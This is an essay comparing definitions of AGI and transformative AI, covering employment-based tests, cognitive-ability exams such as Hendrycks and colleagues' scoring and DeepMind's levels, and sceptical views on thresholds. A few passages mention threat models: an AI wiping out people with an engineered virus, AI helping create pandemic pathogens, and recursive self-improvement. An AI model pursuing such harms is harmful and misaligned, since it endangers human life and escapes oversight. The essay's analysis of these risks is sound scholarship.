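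Few of the definitions mention cost. The contest's definition does, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders turned it into a limit of $25 an hour for AI that does the work of one person. A system that kept a firm's books flawlessly for $900 an hour would satisfy the Charter's wording for bookkeeping, but no firm would want it. Mann's test accounts for cost indirectly, because employers are unlikely to hire anyone at that price.

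It also matters whether a single system has to do everything. Nilsson wanted engineers to pass his test with general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, not with a special machine for each one. In a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he quoted Alan Turing's remark that one universal machine makes it unnecessary to have endless different machines for different jobs. But his measure of progress, the fraction of jobs that machines can do, would be the same with either approach. Growiec and Prettner allow for a "suite" of algorithms, and the Charter uses the plural "systems". A thousand narrow programs could therefore meet several definitions of artificial general intelligence even if none of them were general.

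Finally, a definition can require that machines actually do the work or only that they be able to do it. Nilsson first wrote that AI programs must be able to perform the jobs, and later made explicit that his test was the capability to automate them, whether or not anyone had done so. Growiec and Prettner's machines would automate all labour "if implemented". Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people, which is an effect, but asked their respondents when the replacement would become feasible, which is a capability. The gap between capability and effect could be long, and *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, which treats the automation of tasks as a common indicator of transformative AI, notes significant uncertainty about the time between the technology's creation, its deployment and the transformation of society. Some people might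 keep working even if machines were better than people at everything. Foresight Institute cites the economic law of comparative advantage, by which a more productive party generally benefits from trading with a less productive one.

Because the contest was about existential risk, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders decided that its AGI had to be in large-scale use by 2043. They thought an AI that wiped people out in one exceptional act, such as releasing an engineered virus, would not need to do ordinary jobs or do them cheaply, so the price and range of its work would matter only if the danger came from AI doing ordinary tasks in bulk. That would require deployment.

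Their arithmetic shows how much these choices can matter. They split the forecast into ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. They gave a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms would be invented and a 40% chance that someone would then find a way for AI to learn faster than humans, which makes 24% for both. The limit of $25 an hour (16%) lowers this to below 4%, and the requirement for cheap robots (60%) to 2.3%. The need to build enough chips and power stations, and to avoid regulation, wars and other interruptions, brings it down to 0.4%. The estimates date from 2023 and are easy to dispute, but the fall from 24% to 0.4% comes entirely from cost, robots and deployment. A reader whose definition of AGI included none of these could accept all their numbers and still arrive at a forecast 60 times higher.

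### A thousand jobs

To see the differences, suppose an economy has 1,000 jobs. Of these, 400 are desk jobs that pay $70,000 a year, and 600 are in-person jobs, such as nursing and bricklaying, that pay $40,000. Desk workers earn $28 million in total and in-person workers earn $24 million, so total wages are $52 million. For simplicity, assume that every job has the same number of tasks, that each task accounts for an equal share of its job's pay, that no two jobs share a task, and that in-person jobs involve no desk work.

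Two hypothetical AI systems are each slightly better and slightly cheaper than an expert at whatever they can do. The complete system can do every desk job from beginning to end, so it covers 40% of jobs, 40% of tasks, 54% of wages (28 ÷ 52) and all non-physical work. The partial system can do 80% of the tasks in each desk job, so it covers 32% of all tasks, 43% of wages (0.8 × 28 ÷ 52) and 80% of non-physical work, but it can't do any whole job.

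| Definition | Name | Complete system | Partial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Human-level AI, AGI | Scores 40% | Scores 0% |
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI | Yes by wages, no by jobs or tasks | No |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 50% level | Transformative AI | Yes by wages, no by tasks | No |
| Schukraft and Favaloro's contest | AGI | No | No |
| METR | AGI | Yes | Arguable |
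| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Transformative AI, AGI | Yes | No |
| Growiec and Prettner | Transformative AI | No | No |

The complete system is AGI by METR's definition but not by the contest's, and it is transformative AI by Mann's definition but not by Growiec and Prettner's. Its status under the Charter depends on whether "most" refers to jobs or to money. A reader can therefore infer very little from the name alone, since METR's and Mann's definitions agree about this system despite using different terms.

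Whether a system passes Mann's test also depends on what people earn. The complete system would fail if the desk jobs paid less than $60,000. If they paid $55,000 instead of $70,000, for example, it would cover 48% of wages, although it could do exactly the same things.

Whether the partial system meets METR's definition depends on whether 80% is a "vast majority" and on which tasks it can't do. If those tasks include keeping a long project on course, the system fails, because the definition specifically includes projects that last for months. Mann's test is stricter, because an employer who hired the system would soon notice that a fifth of the work wasn't getting done.

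### The moving basket

In 1800 most people in most countries worked on the land. Machines have since taken over most of that work, including ploughing, reaping and threshing. Yet nobody says that machines now do most economically valuable work, because people moved into other jobs and food became cheap, which changed the work that such a definition refers to. Nilsson was aware of this in 2005. MIRI reports that he chose to test the capability to automate jobs, rather than their actual automation, partly because many jobs of his day would probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips had.

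The problem can make a successful AI look like a failure. Suppose that employers in the 1,000-job economy hand all their desk work to the complete system, and that the 400 former desk workers find new in-person jobs at $40,000. People now hold only in-person jobs, none of which the AI can do. The share of jobs it can do has fallen from 40% to zero because it took over all the desk work.

Counting the AI's own earnings in the total doesn't help much. If competition cuts the price of desk work to 1% of what it was, and demand stays the same, the AI earns $280,000 a year while people earn $40 million. By that measure, the AI does less than 1% of the economy's work.

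A natural reply is to fix the year the tasks are drawn from, as Karnofsky did with 2016. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did much the same by asking about tasks that people were paid to do at the time, and Korinek and Suh assume in their model that the tasks never change. A fixed basket of tasks is a good measure of how much a technology matters. Someone in 1800 who learned that farm machinery would be a tiny part of a modern economy might conclude that it wouldn't be important. They would learn much more from hearing that machines would do most of the work of 1800.

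But by the same standard, tractors and combine harvesters passed a milestone in automation, even though they can't learn. Ordinary software could do the same by gradually taking over the jobs of 2016 across fifty years while people moved on to new ones. No one living through it would think AGI had arrived in any particular year. Fixing the year therefore works best over short periods, when the basket has had little time to change. It seems good enough for a forecast about the next decade but poor for one about the next century.

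The other reply is to require that AI also do the new work. The strictest definitions already include this, because an AI that can do every economically valuable task can also do the work in any new occupation people move into. The disadvantage is that a few tasks that are hard to automate can then delay the milestone forever. In their survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpreted 15 people's answers for the 99% level as "never", but only 5 people's answers for the 50% level.

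Requiring AI to do the new work can also make the definition miss an enormous change. Suppose AI did all the world's cognitive work for almost no money, while people still earned good wages from manual work. AI would be unable to do almost everything that people then did for a living, so the milestone would not have been reached. A defender could accept this, on the grounds that people in such a world would see that AI still couldn't do most jobs. But the definition would still leave out the automation of all cognitive work.

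Another practical difficulty is that nobody can list the jobs of 2040. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found it unclear what creating new economically useful work would mean. The best evidence today about AI's ability to do future jobs is how quickly it learns an unfamiliar one. Nilsson's call for "educable" systems and the contest's phrase about quick and affordable training both seem to reflect this. But a test of how well AI learns unfamiliar work is largely a test of general ability.

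### Why count work at all

The strongest argument for this view is that work is observable. An employer doesn't need a theory of intelligence to tell whether the accounts balance and the customers come back. The history of AI suggests that such theories are unreliable. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his colleagues thought in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and that the mathematician I. J. Good still expected in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would be very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". Machines went on to beat the best human players, yet in 2013 MIRI thought AGI was still several decades away.

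The definition does not depend on how a machine works, which is an advantage for the same reason. MIRI describes Google's early driverless car as depending on "cheats", such as very precise maps of almost every road in the country. We can test whether the car can do a taxi driver's job just by checking whether passengers reach their destinations, including on roads that nobody has mapped, without deciding whether a car that relies on such maps understands driving.

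Observation also has limits. A vocational exam may test only the part of a job that fits into an exam. Mann's version is better in this respect because an employer with money at stake judges the work itself. But it suits only jobs that people can do remotely, since an employer would almost certainly notice that a roofer's helper was a robot.

Paid work is also an incomplete guide to what AI can do to the world. Caring for one's own children is unpaid work, so a count weighted by pay leaves it out. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that designing something to wipe out all life is not an economically useful task. An AI that could do only that would score zero on the employment test, even though it would be extremely dangerous. The contest's addition of "strategically valuable" tasks partly addresses this, though it is hard to say what share of strategic value a single task represents.

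Measuring how much work AI can automate is a much better guide to what it will do to workers than testing its reasoning or knowledge. Most people live mainly on what they can earn from work, and Growiec and colleagues explain why this keeps incomes from being even more unequal. Everyone has exactly one brain, whereas a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. AI that takes over paid work moves income away from brains, which everybody has, and towards capital, which few people own much of. A definition based on the share of wages at risk tracks this shift directly, unlike any test of reasoning or knowledge.

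This advantage depends on the unit, though. Suppose that employers in the 1,000-job economy adopt the partial system and combine what is left of every five desk jobs into one. If they want no more desk work than before, 80 people can now do what 400 used to do, and 320 lose their jobs. By Nilsson's count, the system still can't do any job. Counting tasks weighted by pay would have shown, before anyone was dismissed, that it could do 43% of the economy's work. Whole jobs are easier to observe, but anyone who adopts this view out of concern for workers should count tasks and weight them by pay.

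## The third view: AGI is a breadth of ability, whatever it does to the economy

Some researchers think a definition of AGI should ignore jobs and pay, and consider only how many kinds of thinking a machine can do and how well it does each one. Similarly, a surgeon who loses her job because she moves to a country that doesn't recognise her licence still has her skill.

### An examination borrowed from psychology

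*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition of this kind. An AI counts as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", where versatility means breadth of ability and proficiency means depth. The comparison is with one such adult, not with the combined knowledge of educated people, and it leaves out physical skills.

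To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory grew out of more than a century of work in which psychologists gave people many different mental tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at remembering lists are usually good at remembering stories too, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the theory's three layers: dozens of narrow abilities, a smaller number of broad ones such as processing speed, and general intelligence at the top. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

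Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and made each worth 10 points out of 100. They then divided the points among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking pieces of information, such as a face and a name, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for recalling things exactly, such as a grocery list. A grader judges how well the system does on each narrower ability and adds up the points. A total of 100 means AGI. The authors specify tasks but no fixed set of questions, because a system can do well on a particular dataset without having mastered the task it is meant to test.

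They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
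| Working memory | Holding information in mind while using it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
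| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 in the abilities closest to school subjects, but zero for storing new memories. It could discuss a long document it was given, but would remember none of it in the next session. Developers could partly make up for this by supplying the whole history again each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and think this one becomes too expensive and unreliable for work that builds up over weeks.

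In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though both models were well out of date. Adam Khoja, a co-author, had expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, though he thought memory storage would need a breakthrough. In Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident in that forecast, but he gave no new score.

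### What an average can hide

A system that scores 90% in all ten abilities gets the same total, 90, as one that scores 100% in nine of them and zero in long-term memory storage. The second system could pass almost any medical exam, but as a family doctor it would not remember its patients from one visit to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use much the same example to warn that their total can mislead, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside it. A system could reach even Khoja's 95-point threshold with only half marks for memory storage if it were perfect at everything else.

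Fourati's solution is to use averages that penalise weak spots. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the percentage scores for the ten abilities, the general formula is

M = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the scores), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean.

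| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten abilities | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100% in nine, 10% in memory storage | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 100% in nine, 0% in memory storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati's own measure is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (an earlier version of its total) to 24. Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24 is much closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason a percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of human ability.

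Strict averages can also exaggerate an improvement. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%. Saying that the model had acquired a limited memory would describe the improvement better than either figure. Publishing the ten scores seems better than combining them in any way.

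### Levels in place of a total

Two years before this points system, a team at Google DeepMind had proposed grading depth and breadth separately. The team included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. After comparing nine earlier definitions, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out a scheme they called "Levels of AGI". It has five levels of performance:

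- *Emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- *Competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- *Expert*: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- *Exceptional*, originally "virtuoso": at or above the 99th percentile.
- *Superhuman*: better than every human.

A system at any level can be narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT in 2023 was only an "emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. To reach a level of general AI, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. "Levels of AGI" puts particular weight on learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It treats "competent AGI" as closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and places OpenAI's Charter definition nearer "exceptional".

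"Competent" is a higher bar than it sounds, because Morris and colleagues compare the system on each task only with adults who have the relevant skill. A competent AGI would have to match the median translator at translating and the median programmer at programming, and probably no human could do that across most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the abilities of only one well-educated person, so a system might score 100 on their exam without being a competent AGI on DeepMind's scale.

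The scheme is more a way to organise test results than a test. Morris and colleagues didn't decide which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but below 100%. They wanted testers to keep adding tasks, and to withhold the label as long as they could find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticised the scheme for allowing only two degrees of breadth, "narrow" and "general", and proposed five. This correction is reasonable because a system that can do a thousand tasks is hard to place in either group.

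In March 2026 a DeepMind team, again including Legg, published a method for producing the missing measurements. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these.

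Evaluators would first give the system a range of private tests for each faculty, checked by an independent party. They would then give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and calculate what percentage of them the system beats in each faculty. The system might beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning.

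Burnell and colleagues don't add these results up. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty has clearly not matched the generality of human intelligence. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) similarly base a system's level of AGI on what it does worst. They calculated that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics competition, but one standard deviation below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. If those were the only two tasks that mattered, the puzzles alone would determine its level.

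This avoids the problem with averages, but so far it is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of imaginary systems, and found that existing tests barely cover attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to judging intelligence by the skills a system has. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, as arguing that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had.

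Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge, and neither has encountered a particular board game. One reaches club standard after 50 games and the other after five million. They would then score the same on a test of playing strength, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, even if the second later becomes world champion. People are efficient learners, and *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT 5* gives the example of learning to drive in a few dozen hours. The learner has already spent years watching how objects and other people move, which is why the allowance for prior knowledge matters. That allowance is hard to calculate, especially for a model trained on much of the internet.

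Changes in which jobs exist are a problem for definitions based on work, but less of a problem for Chollet's, since an efficient learner could take up occupations that don't exist yet. In the other definitions in this family, learning is one component among several. Morris and colleagues think it is essential because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. In Hendrycks and colleagues' exam, the most relevant items are induction (4 points), adapting to unstated rules (1 point) and storing new information (10 points). A system that scored zero on all three could still get 85 out of 100.

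But people want AGI to be capable as well as efficient at learning. A hospital that needs a scan read doesn't care how many scans the program studied first. Where data are plentiful, an inefficient learner can become as capable as an efficient one, and an efficient learner that hasn't studied anything yet is no use to the hospital. Chollet's distinction matters most where examples are scarce, as with a new disease. Efficient learning is probably necessary for AI to be as adaptable as people, but it isn't enough to make AI as capable as they are.

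### Why test the machine

All these definitions have the practical advantage that a laboratory can apply them before anyone outside has used the system. Morris and colleagues made this one of their principles. If a system had to be in use to count as AGI, a licensing law or public opposition could determine whether AGI existed. The result of an ability test also doesn't depend on what people earn, unlike that of Mann's Economic Turing Test.

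Early testing can also give warning. Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues point out that measures based on AI's economic impact will always lag behind the technology, as the growth statistics did with steam. A profile of abilities could be ready before a model's release and would show which abilities the model still lacked. If a system matched people in everything except memory, governments would know to watch research on memory.

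The total score is a much poorer guide to particular dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can create a pandemic pathogen and AI that can do all AI research without people. A system that can do either might still score below 100 because it can't keep a musical beat. Testing for those abilities directly would give better warning.

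### Whether humans are the right template

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities vary among people, and machines may not follow the same pattern. Psychologists can use a few puzzles to measure a broad ability because they know from long experience what else people who solve those puzzles can usually do. Khoja and Hiscott illustrate how this inference can fail with AI using Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete visual patterns. The best models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when testers described the patterns in words than when they showed the pictures. A low score on the pictures, which in a person would suggest weak reasoning, seems to have come mainly from poor vision.

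A list of human abilities will also miss abilities that humans lack. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues warn of an "anthropomorphization trap", in which evaluators may watch only for human-like strengths and overlook the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to copy. Burnell and colleagues add that they test what a system can do, not how it does it, and that they would use several formats for each faculty so that one awkward format matters less. These are good reasons to start from a human list, because a machine that can't learn or remember lacks something important, however it works inside. They give us less reason to think that a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine, so evaluators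 need to check this for each test.

Evaluators also have to decide which tools count as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit that a history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as a workaround that can hide a weak memory. This decision can greatly affect scores. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' supporting software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved the model's memory.

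### Whether the score means anything outside the test

*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that weighting each ability equally is a choice, and other weights would be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%. If the three kinds of memory counted double instead, it would score 50%. The claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI therefore depends on the weights as well as the model. The weights affect only how far a system appears to be from AGI, not whether it reaches 100%, because a system with full marks in every ability scores 100% under any weighting.

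The choice of abilities is harder to defend in this way, since anything left off the list has a weight of zero. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition and social cognition among their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate category for either, and they give only one point to planning, which is a central part of Burnell and colleagues' executive functions. They give mathematics 10 points, while Burnell and colleagues don't list it as a separate faculty. Two careful teams both started from research on human cognition and produced quite different lists, so a system could do noticeably better on one than on the other.

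The most serious doubt is whether a high score means a system can do useful work. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that makes human labour economically obsolete. Burnell and colleagues expect each of their faculties to matter in practice, but concede that researchers have yet to show this. They also insist that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will actually do.

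Low scores on these tests are probably more informative than high ones. A system that can't plan is likely to struggle with a long project, whatever else it is good at. One that beats most people in all ten faculties may still disappoint an employer, because the tests measure ability, not how the system tends to behave. An accountant with an excellent memory and flawless reasoning may still falsify the accounts. Burnell and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study such tendencies separately, along with how fast the system responds.

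Even a general system that works well may not change society much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that to have that effect, a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. Supporters of the ability view can accept this because they aim to define a kind of machine, not to forecast its effects.

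## The fourth view: there is no single point of arrival

Defining AGI purely as a kind of machine doesn't explain why people outside the laboratory should care when it arrives. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, doubt that they should. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that AI's effects don't change abruptly at any threshold of capability. In their view, if a company announced that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently.

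### Why an announcement might change nothing

Kapoor and Narayanan think the common comparison between the pursuit of AGI and the Manhattan Project is a poor one, because they expect AGI to arrive less obviously and less suddenly than the first atomic bomb did. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use had immediate consequences for the war and the balance of power. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan guess that people judge a model by the work they know, and that turning a general ability into a useful product is much harder in some fields than in others.

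People who hold this view expect AI's economic consequences to come slowly because firms first have to build products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. These changes took decades with electricity and computing. In the meantime, they expect people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do.

"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects the idea that people must lose control of AI once it is capable enough. It defines capability as what a system can do when given a task, and power as how much the system is able to change its surroundings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, order materials and direct experiments. A capable enough system could prove theorems on its own, but to order materials it would need someone to give it a purchasing account, and people can withhold that access however capable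 the system becomes.

Kapoor and Narayanan find a flaw in each kind of definition. Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, describe the state of the world as well as the machine. No laboratory test could show that AI outperforms medical researchers at their jobs if society won't let it run large experiments on patients. Those based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands causes, are very hard to check. Those based on test scores encourage developers to improve the scores without making the system more useful. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

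Narayanan restated the case in a July 2026 keynote in Seoul, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He accepted that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, and thought that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even without improving. But he denied that anything a company does in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His position is compatible with Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI, because a transition can be enormous without having a starting date.

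Both authors acknowledge an important exception to this argument. If AI could improve itself in a loop, progress might speed up without limit, and some effects might then be abrupt. They want early warning systems for this, but point out that definitions of AGI don't mention self-improvement, and that either could come without the other. That is a good reason to distrust the word "AGI", but they still concede that at least one threshold may matter.

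The point about slow adoption also applies only to effects that need wide adoption, and one person making a pandemic pathogen with AI's help would not need it. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that people should restrict access, but the restrictions would have to be in place before AI could give that help, so governments would need to know when AI was close to that point.

### General at which tasks?

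Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, raises a more basic problem, which is that "general" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the tasks. Majumdar writes the claim that a system A is AGI as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where T is a set of tasks, μ is the weight each task gets, Π is the method of scoring, and B is the budget of time, data and computing power. To qualify, the system has to meet nine conditions. For example, it must succeed at most of the tasks by weight, learn from earlier ones, and judge accurately how likely it is to succeed.

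Majumdar's central result is that a system can be AGI under one set of weights and not under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the system does well, so that it passes, and then on a task it does badly, so that it fails. This is a rather extreme case, because even a chess program would pass the test of breadth if chess got all the weight. But the result also holds in ordinary cases. A family doctor who can treat nearly every patient in Oslo might treat far fewer successfully in a region where malaria is common.

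Another theorem concerns small changes to the weights. Suppose a system must succeed at 95% of tasks by weight to count as AGI, and it can do everything except fold laundry, which currently has no weight. If laundry gets 6% of the weight, the system succeeds at only 94% and no longer counts as AGI. Majumdar calls the changes that can have this effect "arbitrarily small", but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the rules allow, which is 5% here. If a system fails at a share f of the tasks and the rules allow a share δ, it still passes the breadth test after any change smaller than δ − f. For example, a system that fails at 1% when the limit is 5% still passes after any change of less than four percentage points. A small change can therefore disqualify only a system that is already close to the limit.

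Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly classify every possible AI system as AGI or not. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for all possible programs. Majumdar infers that an AI can't reliably certify its own generality, and that self-improvement plans that depend on such certification make no sense.

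The theorem doesn't stop people from testing a particular system. Programmers have proved some programs correct, even though no tool can find every bug in every program. If an examination has a finite list of tasks with a time limit on each, evaluators can run them all, or a sample if the list is too long. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random according to the agreed weights, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate on the full list, weighted the same way, is below 1%. A system that improves itself may need only good evidence that the new version is better, which is all human engineers usually have.

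Majumdar calls undefined forecasts of AGI "category errors", but allows claims about AGI once someone has specified the tasks, weights, scoring and budget. Hendrycks and colleagues specify most of these, so this objection doesn't apply to their definition, although others may dislike their choices. The theorem about small changes doesn't affect their threshold either, because a system with full marks has no failures to weight more heavily.

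### A missing scale, and one threshold that would matter

Choosing the tasks is difficult partly because nobody has a good theory of which abilities AI will acquire together. Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, complained about this in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), written after an AI conference. He pointed out that people talk about "strong AI", "transformative AI", "AGI" and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) without any standard way to define what AI can do. Researchers were collecting plenty of data on AI's abilities and use but had few theories to explain them. They mostly had rules of thumb, such as that language models are better at tasks that are short, need little context, or have results that are easy to check.

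Cunningham thought the best concrete measure was probably METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Economists could then ask what would happen once AI could do a one-month task. His own favourite was how fast the best technologies get more efficient, measured by things like transistor density and maize yields. If AI becomes useful for invention, these should start to improve faster. This measure avoids the need to define AI's capabilities but, like other measures of impact, it would lag behind the technology.

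Six months later, Cunningham (2026) described a threshold he thought would matter enormously. *Taking AGI Literally* defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He imagines 100 million such workers, doubling in number every year. Once they make up most of the workforce, total labour also roughly doubles each year. If labour receives two thirds of income, the standard production formula implies that this alone raises output by 2^(2/3) − 1, or about 59% a year. (Cunningham's draft gives a third, which appears to be a slip.) Growth would speed up further as some of the extra output went into new machines and buildings.

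He has a strong reply to the argument about slow adoption. Suppose firms adopt new technology so slowly that they would need 20 years to close half of a fixed gap between their actual and potential output. If potential output doubles every year, it will be 32 times its starting level after five years, and actual output will have more than doubled even at that slow pace of adoption. The delays seen with electricity are therefore a poor guide if AI's potential grows this fast.

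Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it would, because they expect the slowest sectors to hold back the rest. By Cunningham's definition, though, AGI hasn't arrived while any task still needs a human. This makes his threshold important almost by definition. It is also unlikely to surprise anyone, since AI would presumably have taken over a great deal of work before it could do the last few tasks. Cunningham is unsure how much of his disagreement with people who expect milder effects is about definitions.

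### Clear from afar, vague close up

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offered a different reply to the sceptics in June 2026. He argued that growing dispute about AGI may show that it is near, rather than that the idea is incoherent, because a destination can be clear from afar and vague close up. A driver 50 miles from London can easily point towards it, but may later drive through suburbs for half an hour without being able to tell where London began.

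Toner uses much the same picture to reach the opposite conclusion, that the term AGI now misleads people. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which was a helpful direction to point in when all AI was narrow. Today's best systems are inside that cloud, meeting some definitions but falling well short of others. Narayanan compares AGI to Hawaii, a group of islands that explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as they approach.

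Irving seems right that the term AGI is not incoherent. Almost everyone would agree that a chess computer isn't AGI and that a machine meeting Cunningham's strict definition is, and a word with clear cases on both sides can be useful even if there are many doubtful ones between them. Irving's reply is much weaker as evidence that AGI is near, because people disagreed about the definition long before AI came close to meeting any version of it. Disputes can also grow because money depends on them, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare that some system is AGI. Even if today's AI is among the doubtful cases, nobody knows how long it will take to build a system that is clearly AGI.

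Kapoor and Narayanan's main claim still holds, because it is about effects. If AGI has no sharp boundary, we have even less reason to expect sudden effects on the day somebody announces it. But systems far short of AGI still differ greatly from systems that clearly qualify, so a government that sees AI approaching broad human ability has reason to prepare even if it can't name a day of arrival. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore go too far when they treat AGI as irrelevant to policy. Majumdar's demand for precision still holds wherever somebody has to settle a bet or enforce a contract. It applies equally to "transformative AI", which Vinding found too vague for forecasts.

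### Replacing one threshold with several

Toner suggests that anyone who expects AI to bring a drastic change should name the specific development that would cause it. Fully automated AI research might make AI improve extremely quickly, while AI as adaptable as people might cause permanent job losses. AI that could supply its own energy and chips would no longer need humans, and if AI could suffer, that would change how people ought to treat it. These developments could happen years apart, and some might never happen.

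The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines one such milestone, the "automated coder," as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's two later milestones are AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

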